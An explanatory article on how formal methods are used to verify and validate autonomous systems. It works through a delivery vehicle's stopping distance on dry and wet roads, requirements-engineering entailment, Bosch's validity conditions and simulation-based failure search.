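# Formal methods for validating complex autonomous systems through repeated design and testing

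## What does it mean to validate an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless taxi or a delivery drone. Verification means checking such a system, or a model of it, against an explicit specification. Validation means establishing that the system serves its real purpose in its real surroundings without unreasonable risk. A system can pass verification and fail validation because the people who write the specification may make false assumptions about the world. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, apply most directly to verification. Researchers have tried to make them useful for validation too, mostly by alternating between changing a design and checking it.

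Software engineering has long distinguished verification from validation. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, describe verification as a check of consistency between two descriptions, for example between program code and its detailed design. Validation compares a description, or the running system, with what people need, so it always involves human judgement. Even when a specification is precise enough to leave no doubt about whether a given behaviour conforms to it, people can still disagree about whether it is the right specification, and checking more code against it will not settle that.

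Some sources use these terms differently. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) uses "verification" for the whole process of establishing justified confidence in a system. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* includes searching for failures in simulation under "validation". On the definitions above, that search is verification because it looks for violations of a stated property.

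Safety is the most important need for machines in public places. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the German engineering company Bosch, counts a system as valid if it poses no unreasonable risk to its users and to society (and, less importantly, to its manufacturer). The term "unreasonable" comes from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, where it describes risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral ideas. This requirement is less strict than perfection, which the paper considers unattainable for any complex system in public surroundings. It is still stricter than the requirement for driver assistance, where a human continuously supervises the machine and deals with the hazards it misses.

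### A vehicle that passes its check

Take a small delivery vehicle that drives at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Its sensors detect an obstacle at a distance of 20 m, and it starts to brake 0.5 s after detection. During that half second it keeps its speed v and covers 0.5v metres. Braking at a constant deceleration a takes another v²/(2a) metres, so the stopping distance is

d = 0.5v + v²/(2a).

The developers require the vehicle to stop before any stationary obstacle in its path. They assume that the brakes slow it at 4 m/s², a figure they measured on dry asphalt. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 5 m before it brakes and 12.5 m while braking, for a total of 17.5 m, which leaves 2.5 m to spare. The stopping distance is shorter at lower speeds, so the calculation covers those too. If an engineer also proves that the program always issues the brake command in time, the verification is complete and correct.

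When it rains, the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s² on the wet road. The vehicle still travels 5 m before it brakes, but it now needs another 20 m to stop, for a total of 25 m. It reaches the obstacle at 5 m/s. The sensors detected the obstacle at 20 m, the program reacted within half a second, and the brakes applied all the force that the surface allowed. The vehicle hit the obstacle because the assumption about the road was wrong, even though the program was correct.

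The false assumption can also be about people rather than physics. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise control that receives four facts as input: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. A model checker, a program that explores every situation a model allows, would have to try all 16 combinations each time the controller reads its sensors, and the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. The developers therefore assume that no driver presses both pedals at once, which removes four of the 16. If pressing both pedals crashes the controller, verification still succeeds because the model checker never tries that input, and the fault goes undetected until a driver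 triggers it.

An autonomous system can also fail when each of its parts works as designed. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle with a planner that sets its path, a steering controller that limits the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism, and a safety system that brakes hard if the vehicle strays from the path towards an obstacle. When the vehicle makes a tight turn from low speed to merge into traffic, opposite a concrete barrier, the steering cannot turn fast enough to follow the path. The vehicle drifts towards the barrier, and the safety system slows it down. The lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the vehicle can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the behaviour to a poor choice of parameters for the geometry of the planned paths and found no inherent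 flaw in the software design. In effect, the designers had assumed that the steering could follow any path the planner produced.

### The basic terms

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. The delivery vehicle's specification might say that if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the vehicle stops before any stationary obstacle that it first detects at 20 m. The collision in the rain does not violate this specification, because the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s² on a wet road. Specifications can also be faulty. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two official driving handbooks from Singapore, one of which recommends a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. When a parked car blocks most of a lane with such a line, no vehicle can pass it and obey both rules.

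A trajectory is one run of the system in its surroundings. For the delivery vehicle, it consists of the position and speed at each moment from detection to standstill or impact. Software that searches for failures often scores each trajectory by how close it comes to violating the specification. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* calls this score robustness. A natural score for the vehicle is the distance left over, which is 2.5 m on the dry road and −5 m on the wet one.

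An environment model is the developers' description of the surroundings. It covers where obstacles can be, how they move and how much grip the road offers. Any proof about the vehicle applies to the vehicle as it behaves inside this model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that formal methods in general provide guarantees about the model rather than the actual system.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and traffic, for which the developers intend the system. For the delivery vehicle, it could be "residential streets, by day, on dry roads". Without the word "dry", the domain would include conditions that the developers' calculation never covered. A machine that is safe inside its domain can be dangerous outside it. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that must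 land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection. This seldom happens in a suburb, but in a city dense concrete buildings weaken the signal, and the drone is more likely to land on a delivery robot. The paper therefore proposes that regulators certify each combination of use and context rather than the drone alone.

An open context is a set of surroundings that nobody can describe completely and that changes over time. Public roads are the standard example. Poddey and colleagues add that what is relevant in such surroundings depends on the machine. For example, metal structures by the roadside may be highly relevant for a vehicle with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant for one without a heat sensor. The context is still open when a vehicle is limited to an operational design domain such as dry residential streets, because wet leaves, spilled oil and loose gravel can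 all turn up there.

An assumption is a statement about the system or its surroundings that a design step or a check depends on. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between a guarantee about a model and a guarantee about the deployed system. If the guarantee holds for the model and the assumptions hold in the world, the guarantee carries over. If an assumption fails, nobody should rely on the guarantee, though the system might still behave well by luck. The delivery vehicle depends on several assumptions, and the formula gives the margin on each. With the other values unchanged, a vehicle at 10 m/s can still stop in time if braking falls to about 3.3 m/s², if the reaction takes 0.75 s, or if detection comes at 17.5 m. Even on a dry road, fog could therefore shorten the detection distance too much for the vehicle to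 stop in time.

Such margins are easy to work out once someone has written the assumption down, but often no one has. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time protection of computer-controlled physical systems. They found that researchers frequently underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely state those about neural networks explicitly.

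Evidence is anything that bears on whether an assumption or claim is true, such as a proof, simulation or measurement. It can mislead if it rests on the same assumptions about the world as the design. A hundred successful stops on a dry test track would seem to confirm that the delivery vehicle is safe, but would provide no information about how it stops in rain. Poddey and colleagues consider such evidence more harmful than none, because it gives developers support for a false belief.

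A safety argument, which regulators usually call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The delivery vehicle's argument would contain the stopping-distance calculation, the check of the program and the claim that "the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on every road in the operational design domain". The only evidence for that claim would be tests on dry asphalt. On June 24, 2026, UNECE, the United Nations body for vehicle rules, adopted a regulation on driverless vehicles built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and according to UN News (2026) they must do so through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The draft also required them to describe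 the operational design domain (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

### Propose, check, learn, change

Neither proof nor road testing has been enough on its own to validate an autonomous system. A proof covers every trajectory of a model, but the model may omit real conditions such as rain, which road tests can include but only sample. Both methods also have limits on ordinary software. Pezzè and Young note that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish, and that most interesting questions about program behaviour run into the same difficulty. They illustrate the limits of exhaustive testing with a program that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible inputs, so testing them all at one per nanosecond would take nearly 600 years. (They print 30,000 years because they round 2⁶⁴ up to 10²¹.)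 Recent proposals therefore combine methods. One engineering framework, *IDDMBSE* (2026), combines proofs about models with experiments and monitoring during operation.

In the design-validation loop, developers propose a design, check it, and use what they learn to change the design or its assumptions before checking again. The first design for the delivery vehicle was to drive at 10 m/s, and it passed a check that assumed dry-road braking. A brake test in the rain then measured a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², so the developers rewrote the specification to require a safe stop at any braking strength down to that value. The stop from 10 m/s on a wet road then became a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the design violates its specification. Thinking of the rain was harder than finding this counterexample, which a computer can do quickly.

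The developers could lower the speed to 8 m/s, which brings the wet stopping distance down to 4 + 12.8 = 16.8 m, fit a sensor with a range of more than 25 m, or take wet roads out of the operational design domain. Each repair relies on an assumption that they must check in the next round. A longer-range sensor must keep its range in heavy rain, and a ban on wet roads helps only if the vehicle, or someone in charge of it, detects that the road is wet. The slower vehicle can stop within 20 m only if the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². If ice cut braking to 1 m/s², it would need 36 m to stop.

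How far back the developers go also matters. Poddey and colleagues observe that development proceeds by refinement, with each more detailed description built only on the one before. If an early description leaves out something relevant, later refinement cannot restore it, so the developers have to return to the level where it was lost. In the braking example, faster software would not have made up for a model that left out rain, because even an instant reaction leaves 20 m of braking and no margin.

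The loop can continue after release. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their version to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, first for limited uses under close oversight, then for more as evidence comes in. Their testing starts in the laboratory, moves to real surroundings where engineers deliberately put the system into hard situations, and ends in monitored deployment. A bad result at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one, with changed components or a shorter list of permitted contexts.

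Something close to this happened at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. On April 20, 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, failed to stop for a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company tightened its weather-related controls and changed its maps the same day, and initiated a recall of 3,791 vehicles four days later. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a fault in how the cars respond to floodwater they have detected. It says the vehicle may slow but not stop "in response to detecting" a lane that is potentially too flooded to cross. Waymo recalled the cars for a software defect, so the case doesn't cleanly illustrate a correct program relying on a wrong assumption, but its first step was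 to narrow the conditions in which its cars drive. In mid-May, when the company was citing data from 170 million driverless miles, it was still working on the full remedy, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

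## How can "the system is valid" be stated formally?

Researchers have written "the system is valid" as a formula in at least three ways. Requirements engineers, who study how to establish what software should achieve, write it as a logical entailment. Poddey and colleagues write it as a relation between what developers predict, what the machine does and what society can accept. Researchers who look for failures in simulation write it in terms of trajectories. All three can describe the delivery vehicle that stops in 17.5 m on a dry road and hits an obstacle in the rain.

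### Entailment: the requirement must follow

Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson, both computer scientists, felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood basics such as control and what it means to refine a requirement. They published their framework in 1997 in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* and condensed it in 2000 with Carl and Elsa Gunter. It separates the machine, which the developers build, from the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project.

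The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, gives the definitions from the 1997 paper. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that developers can implement directly. Jackson (1997) writes in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. This is narrower than the usual sense of the word. "Stop before the obstacle" would not count as a specification, because a program can access only a sensor's signals, not the obstacle itself.

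The central formula, a "satisfaction argument" in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, is

D, S ⊨ R.

D stands for the domain knowledge (including assumptions), S for the specification and R for the requirement. D, S ⊨ R means that D and S entail R, so R is true in every conceivable situation in which D and S are true. The statements in D and S must also be consistent, because contradictory assumptions would entail any requirement. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this entailment as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

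For the delivery vehicle, the parts could be:

- R: the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle in its path.
- S: the program keeps the measured speed at or below 10 m/s, and it applies full braking 0.5 s after the sensor signals an obstacle.
- D: the speed measurement is correct, the sensor signals every obstacle at a distance of 20 m, and full braking slows the vehicle by at least 4 m/s².

By the earlier calculation, D and S ensure that the vehicle stops within 17.5 m, so R follows.

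On a wet road, the last statement in D is false. The proof is still correct, because it only concerns situations in which D is true, but it no longer gives a reason to believe R. R may still be true. For example, D is also false on a damp road where the brakes deliver 3.5 m/s², but the vehicle stops after 19.3 m without hitting anything.

A false statement of this kind may have contributed to a fatal accident. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and overran the runway. Ladkin reports in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* that two people died. Van Lamsweerde writes that the cause might have been the braking logic's implicit assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. An aquaplaning aircraft slides on a film of water, and its wheels may not turn.

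Van Lamsweerde's example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up. The designers want the brake to release when the driver wants to set off, and they assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the controller can release the brake when the driver does not want to move, even though the program meets its specification. To repair the design, the engineers have to extend the handbrake model to include the air conditioning, or replace the engine-speed signal with a button for the driver.

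Some statements in D are safer to assume than others. Van Lamsweerde calls the formula v²/(2a) for braking distance at constant deceleration a domain property, because it holds by natural law. The statement that every road has a minimum grip is a domain hypothesis, which can turn out false. "Staff clean the sensor every morning" is an expectation about people, which the machine cannot enforce but a written procedure might.

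Van Lamsweerde suggests using obstacle analysis to look for false assumptions. Engineers take a doubtful statement, negate it and work back through possible causes until experts can judge how likely and how serious each one is. For the vehicle, they would start from "the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s²" and arrive at water, ice, worn brake pads and steep descents. This would very probably have identified the rain as a cause. But the method depends on what the engineers already know about brakes and roads, so it protects less well against causes that nobody has described yet.

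The entailment also either holds or fails, so it suits "never hits an obstacle" better than "hits no obstacle in at least 99.99% of stops". Van Lamsweerde notes that deriving specifications from requirements with percentages is much more complicated and that engineers have little support for it.

### Condition 1: expected, effective and valid behaviour

The entailment has no term for what the machine does in the real world, so Poddey and colleagues add one. They start from a triad T of purpose, context and realization. The delivery vehicle's purpose is to bring parcels to people's homes without hurting anyone. Its context is residential streets by day, and its realization is the vehicle itself, with its sensor, brakes and program. These correspond roughly to R, D and S. However, in the entailment, each must be written as a list of statements, and Poddey and colleagues argue that nobody can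 complete any of the three lists.

The context cannot be listed because it is open. The purpose is hard to list because people express only part of what they want. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the aimed purpose, which is what people mean, from the intended purpose, which is what they write down. The vehicle's developers wrote "any stationary obstacle". They probably did not mean it to brake hard for a paper bag, but the question comes up only when somebody thinks of that case. The realization is also a problem, because a complex machine's behaviour emerges from how its parts interact. The vehicle that stuttered in an intersection, for example, had no single faulty part. The three also depend on one another. For example, the choice of sensors affects which parts of the context matter.

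Poddey and colleagues then distinguish:

- the expected behaviour T̄ ("T-bar"), which the developers' model predicts;
- the effective behaviour T† ("T-dagger"), which the built system really shows in its real surroundings;
- the perfectly valid behaviour T̃ ("T-tilde"), which would carry no risk at all.

Since T̃ is out of reach, the goal is the larger set T̃ + loss, which also includes behaviour that causes tolerable harm. The vehicle's expected behaviour is to stop within 17.5 m on every street, but its effective behaviour is to stop within 17.5 m on dry streets and 25 m on wet ones. A valid vehicle would stop in time wherever it drives, though it might occasionally cause tolerable harm, such as scraping a bin.

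The system is valid if it meets what Poddey and colleagues call condition 1:

T̄ ≈ T† (sufficiently and robustly), and T† ∈ {(T̃ + loss)_robust}.

In words, the model has to approximate the real behaviour well enough, and the real behaviour has to lie in the valid set. Both must still be true when conditions get worse than usual.

Either half can fail while the other holds. If the developers measure the brakes in the rain and correct their model, it accurately predicts a 25 m stop on wet roads, but the vehicle is still unsafe. Suppose instead that they had set the speed at 8 m/s from the start and never thought about rain. Their model would predict a stop within 12 m. In the rain the vehicle would need 16.8 m, so the model would be inaccurate, but the vehicle would still avoid the obstacle.

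The word "robustly" rules out behaviour that is valid only by a narrow margin. The vehicle that stops after 19.3 m on a damp road has 0.7 m to spare, and it would hit the obstacle if the road were slightly more slippery.

Nobody can check condition 1 directly. Developers can observe individual stops, but the effective behaviour covers everything the vehicle does in every situation it will ever meet, including situations that do not exist yet. Any claim they make about the whole behaviour depends on a model, for which they must choose what to measure and what to ignore. The valid set is just as hard to determine. Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could classify every possible combination of purpose, context and realization as perfectly valid or not. If that observer wrote down the boundary of the valid set, validation would reduce to verification, since engineers could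 compare the system with the boundary. They note that the boundary would be too intricate to handle even if someone could determine it. They therefore enforce condition 1 indirectly, through a second condition on the assumptions, constraints and evidence that developers record at each stage.

### How the model and the machine drift apart

Poddey and colleagues use "deduction" for any step from one description to a more concrete one, including generalisations from observed cases that logicians would call induction. The delivery vehicle's developers might go from "the vehicle must not hit anything" to "it must stop within 20 m", then to "it must brake at 4 m/s²", and finally to a particular brake that achieved this deceleration on a test track. Each step preserves the meaning of the previous description only under certain assumptions. For example, the choice of brake preserves it only if the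 streets give as much grip as the track. If such an assumption is false, there is a deductive gap between what the earlier description requires and what the later one achieves.

In terms of the entailment, a deductive gap comes from false domain knowledge at one step of a longer chain. Van Lamsweerde also links satisfaction arguments into trees, where the conclusion of one argument becomes a premise of the next and assumptions can enter at any level.

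A deductive gap causes systematic harm. The wrong figure for grip, for example, affects every vehicle in the fleet whenever it rains, while a brake valve that sticks at random affects one vehicle on one day. Poddey and colleagues therefore ask developers to write down and provide evidence for every assumption behind each step.

Their diagram of the problem shows three overlapping circles for the expected, the effective and the valid. A ring around the expected circle represents deviations that assumption monitors can detect. For example, the delivery vehicle might have a monitor that compares the deceleration in every hard stop with the assumed 4 m/s². Each point in the diagram combines a purpose, a context and a realization, so the same vehicle occupies different points on a dry road and on a wet one. Everything that really happens falls into regions 1 to 6.

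| Region | As expected? | Valid? | Monitored? | The delivery vehicle at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No deviation | Stops after 17.5 m on a dry road |
| 2 | Yes | No | No deviation | Hits an obstacle behind a bend that, according to the model's own street map, limits the view to 15 m |
| 3 | No | Yes, by chance | Yes | Stops after 19.3 m on a damp road; the monitor reports weak braking |
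| 4 | No | No | Yes | Needs 25 m on a wet road and hits the obstacle; the monitor reports weak braking |
| 5 | No | No | No | Hits an obstacle because fog has cut the sensor's range to 15 m; the brakes work normally |
| 6 | No | Yes, by chance | No | Stops with 0.5 m to spare because haze has cut the sensor's range to 18 m; nobody notices |

The collisions in regions 2 and 5 are physically the same, with the vehicle detecting the obstacle at 15 m and hitting it at about 4.5 m/s. The developers' model includes the bend in region 2 but not the fog in region 5, so simulation with that model can find only the first collision before anyone builds the vehicle. In region 4, the monitor can reveal the weak braking before there is anything to hit, when the vehicle makes a hard stop at an empty junction on a rainy day. In region 5, the first sign of trouble is the accident, which the developers cannot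 explain with their models.

Regions 7 to 11 cover what never happens. The 17.5 m stop that the model predicts for a wet road is in region 10, because it would be valid if it occurred but the real vehicle never achieves it. Region 7 contains valid possibilities that the design doesn't use, and the remaining regions contain invalid predictions and monitored deviations.

Poddey and colleagues want developers to make region 1 as large as possible and to shrink regions 5 and 6 by widening the ring of monitors. Condition 1 requires regions 2, 4 and 5 to be practically empty, and because it requires an accurate model, it also limits regions 3 and 6. But a monitor helps only with assumptions that somebody has identified. The developers who built a braking monitor had thought about grip but not fog, so they had no monitor for sensor range.

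### Tests that confirm a wrong model

Poddey and colleagues place the misleading argument, in which tests appear to support a false hypothesis, in region 6. It arises because developers tend to build and test the system using the same picture of the world, as with the hundred stops on a dry test track.

That picture can also lead people to misread a result. Suppose the testers run the vehicle on a hazy morning, and it detects the obstacle at 18 m and stops 0.5 m short of it. If the testers record only whether the vehicle stopped in time, they will count the run as further evidence that the sensor works at 20 m, when the 18 m detection is evidence that it doesn't.

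This becomes dangerous when standards change. Suppose the city now requires delivery vehicles to stop at least one metre from any obstacle. The developers conclude that they comply because their model predicts a gap of 2.5 m, but in haze the real gap is half a metre. The vehicle is now invalid even though its behaviour has not changed, and the developers, relying on their model, have no reason to check. For this reason, Poddey and colleagues consider region 6 especially critical near the boundary of tolerable harm.

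They want to handle assumptions outside the model, so that this handling does not share the model's blind spots. Among their sources of evidence, only observation of the real world can provide evidence about regions 5 and 6. But it is hard to show that a sample of real driving represents everything relevant in an open context.

### Trajectories: failures that a computer can count

Condition 1 describes the right goal, but a computer cannot evaluate it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses a formulation that a computer can evaluate. It assumes a system, a simulated environment and a safety property ψ (psi), a specification that every trajectory either satisfies or violates. The environment can disturb the system, for example with a slippery road or a gust of wind. A sequence of disturbances x leads to a trajectory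 f(x), where f is the simulator. A probability model p(x), which comes from experts or data, describes how likely each sequence is.

Engineers usually write ψ in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Corso and colleagues give an example for aircraft:

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100).

The box means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that two aircraft are never within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. For the delivery vehicle, ψ could be □(g > 0), where g is the gap between the vehicle and the obstacle.

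Suppose the developers describe the roads on which their vehicle makes emergency stops as follows (the figures are invented). The disturbance x is the state of the road.

| Road | Share of stops, p(x) | Braking | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Result with an obstacle at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 4 m/s² | 17.5 m | Stops |
| Damp | 7% | 3.5 m/s² | 19.3 m | Stops |
| Wet | 2.9% | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | Collision |
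| Icy | 0.1% | 1 m/s² | 55 m | Collision |

Corso and colleagues define three tasks:

- **Falsification** is to find any x such that f(x) violates ψ. Both "wet" and "icy" are correct answers.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** is to find the x with the highest p(x) among those that violate ψ. The only correct answer is "wet".
- **Failure probability estimation** is to compute P_fail, the probability that a disturbance drawn from p(x) leads to a violation. The answer is 2.9% + 0.1% = 3%.

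In mathematical notation, P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]. The expression in square brackets equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E averages it over p(x). With four kinds of road, the developers can do this by hand. In a realistic simulator, x is a long series of disturbances, and the developers need search algorithms to find failures and statistical methods to estimate how often they occur.

Falsification does not require p(x), so developers can use it before they know how common rain is. The other two tasks help them decide what to repair. If they reduce the speed to 8 m/s, only ice still causes a collision, P_fail falls from 3% to 0.1%, and "icy" becomes the likeliest failure. The likeliest failure can be much less probable than failure overall. If a vehicle could fail in a thousand different ways, each with a probability of 0.01%, it would fail in 10% of stops.

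This formulation can also omit rain. If the developers' p(x) contains only dry roads, falsification finds no failures and P_fail is exactly zero. Both results are correct for the model. Less obviously, p(x) can include rain but give it too low a probability. In a town where emergency stops on wet roads are twice as common as in the table, the vehicle fails in 5.9% of stops, but the developers still calculate 3%. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) makes a similar point about simulated driving. Even billions of miles without an accident are not conclusive unless someone can explain how simulated miles relate to real ones.

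A safety property also covers only part of what people want from a machine. A delivery vehicle that never leaves the depot satisfies □(g > 0). Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). A single simulated run can refute a safety property, but no finite run can refute "the parcel eventually arrives", because the parcel might still arrive later. Developers can make such a property refutable by adding a deadline. One of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to be within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, which a 100-second run can refute.

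Like the Stanford course, Corso and colleagues use "validation" in the broad sense that includes checks against a stated property. Newer teaching material does the same. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), due around November 10, covers falsification and estimating failure probabilities. According to Penguin Random House, it then covers reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach, and monitoring during operation.

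### What each formula takes for granted

When it rains on the delivery vehicle, only condition 1 becomes false. The entailment D, S ⊨ R remains true because wet roads are not among the situations it covers. If p(x) contains only dry roads, "P_fail = 0" also remains true of the simulation. Condition 1 fails because it refers to T†, what the vehicle really does. However, nobody can calculate whether condition 1 holds. It gives no numerical definition of "sufficiently" or "robustly", and Poddey and colleagues give no measure of the distance between T̄ and T†, so two engineers could accept the formula and still disagree about whether a given vehicle satisfies it.

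The entailment and the trajectory formulation can be calculated because their users supply the difficult parts in advance. For the entailment, users supply the domain knowledge and the meaning of the terms. Zave and Jackson use "designation" for an informal description that ties a formal term to the world. The designation of "stationary obstacle" determines whether a flooded stretch of road counts as one, and a proof about obstacles can be correct even if nobody has decided whether it does. For the trajectory formulation, users supply ψ, the simulator, usually p(x), and a rule for when to stop. Corso and colleagues deem a system safe if an adequate search finds no failure or if P_fail is below an acceptable threshold, but they do not specify that threshold.

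These formulas can be combined. Developers can choose "P_fail is below one in a million" as their requirement R and include the simulator and p(x) in the domain knowledge D. The entailment can then express the percentages that van Lamsweerde found awkward, though a wrong p(x) would undermine the conclusion, just as a wrong figure for the brakes would. All of this belongs to the expected behaviour T̄. Condition 1 also covers whether the real vehicle behaves like the simulated one and whether one in a million is good enough, which the calculation leaves out.

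### Can a formula define unreasonable risk?

One might object that stating validity formally is misguided, because validity depends on "unreasonable risk" and no formula can determine what is reasonable. Poddey and colleagues concede much of this. They call tolerated risk a "moving target" and arguments about it "fuzzy", since advertising, court rulings and trends influence what people expect. They deliberately blur the edge of the valid set in their diagram.

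A threshold for P_fail alone cannot capture which failures people find acceptable. Poddey and colleagues note that what people tolerate depends on the cause of the harm, for example on whether it was an act of nature, a random hardware fault or a systematic malfunction. If two delivery vehicles hit obstacles equally often, one because a brake valve occasionally sticks and the other because it fails to detect wheelchairs, their P_fail is the same, but few people would consider them equally acceptable. The developers could add a limit for each group of road users, but they would do so because they had already judged the second vehicle to be worse. Even ψ contains such judgements. Under □(g > 0), a nudge against a bin and a collision with a child are the same violation, and if developers weight collisions by severity, someone has to choose the weights.

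The formulas are still useful despite this objection, because some comparisons need no agreement about acceptable risk. If the vehicle hits a stationary obstacle when driving at 8 m/s, it would also hit it at 10 m/s under the same conditions. Slowing down therefore cannot increase the number of these collisions, whatever level of risk people accept, though it might increase other risks, for instance if impatient drivers start to overtake. Developers can also avoid relying on cases where people disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Poddey and colleagues advise against systems that operate mainly near the unclear boundary of acceptable risk, and a vehicle with a wide margin stays valid under a range of possible standards.

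People have to decide borderline cases, but a formula can at least make clear what they are deciding. For example, a regulator or a court can answer the question "Are collisions in 0.1% of emergency stops acceptable if they all happen on ice?", and the answer can change. In 2019, Poddey and colleagues knew of no unified theory for combining statistical evidence with evidence about systematic faults. They thought such a theory could guide the public discussion and lead to widely accepted criteria for approving a system.

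## How does the Bosch procedure alternate between design and validation?

Nobody can check condition 1 directly, so Poddey and colleagues have developers check a written record of the design, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for those assumptions. Engineers carry out the procedure's four algorithms, numbered 1, 2, 3a and 3b, which look like computer programs. The engineers make part of the design more concrete, write down what the change depends on, and then check the rest of the record for anything that no longer fits. *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (Stellet, Brade and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference version, describes finding violated assumptions as the main goal.

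### The eight parts of a representation

Poddey and colleagues call the record at one level of detail a representation. Level 0 is the most abstract, and each later level is closer to something that a workshop can build. Every representation has eight parts. A first draft for the delivery vehicle could look like this:

| Part | Symbol | Entry for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T̄ | Delivers parcels every working day on residential streets; drives at 10 m/s, detects obstacles at 20 m, reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 4 m/s² |
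| Constraints | Cr | The vehicle must always be able to stop within the range of its sensor |
| Assumptions | A | The program issues the brake command within 0.5 s of detection |
| Assumption monitors | ΔT̄_mon | A timer that signals when the command comes later |
| Constraint monitors | Cr_mon | A program that calculates the current stopping distance and signals when it exceeds 20 m |
| Recovery and degradation strategies | recDegStrat | Slow down until the signal stops; if it persists, park and call an operator |
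| Evidence-based arguments | evArg | The stopping-distance calculation, brake tests, timing tests, the sensor's data sheet |
| Quality criteria | Qc | Every assumption needs measurements from all weather in which the vehicle will drive |

Recovery strategies return the vehicle to normal operation. Degradation strategies reduce what it does to prevent an unacceptable loss, for example by bringing it to a safe stop. Developers use the quality criteria to judge whether their arguments are good enough. Poddey and colleagues say these criteria are complex to derive because they depend on what society expects.

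The constraints come from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within its safety constraints. Her hazard analysis starts from the losses people want to avoid, identifies the system states that could lead to them, and turns those states into constraints. For the delivery vehicle, the loss is an injured pedestrian, the hazardous state is driving too fast to stop within sensor range, and the constraint forbids that state.

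Engineers who work this way do not need to know every cause of a hazardous state in advance. Rain, ice and worn brake pads all lead to the same state, and the constraint covers them as well as causes nobody has thought of. Poddey and colleagues believe that developers can draw up an arguably complete, easily understood list of hazardous states at this abstract level. They also follow Leveson in asking first what the system should do and where, and then what must not happen. Neither question presupposes a technical solution, so developers do not rule out useful designs too early.

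Poddey and colleagues call the combination of assumptions and constraints a "double barrier". If all the assumptions are true, the model is right and the vehicle stops as calculated. If one is false, enforcing the constraints should still prevent the collision.

The second barrier helps only if it doesn't depend on the same false assumption as the first. The constraint monitor in the table calculates the stopping distance from an assumed deceleration of 4 m/s². On a wet road it would still calculate 17.5 m and give no signal, although the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. The two barriers would be independent only if the vehicle measured the road's grip as it drove.

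### Condition 2

Condition 2 requires a complete representation at every level, with arguments that meet the quality criteria:

for every level i, there is a Rep_i such that evArg_i complies with Qc_i.

Developers can check this because it refers only to what they have written down. It substitutes for condition 1 through a chain of arguments. At level 0, developers must argue that the representation fits reality. At each later level, they need only argue that the new representation preserves what the previous one established. If level 0 is right and no later step loses anything, the finished design is also right. For example, an engineer who selects a brake must show that it delivers the deceleration that the level above requires, but need not argue about the town's streets again. Poddey and colleagues consider it unmanageable to compare every step with the whole of reality.

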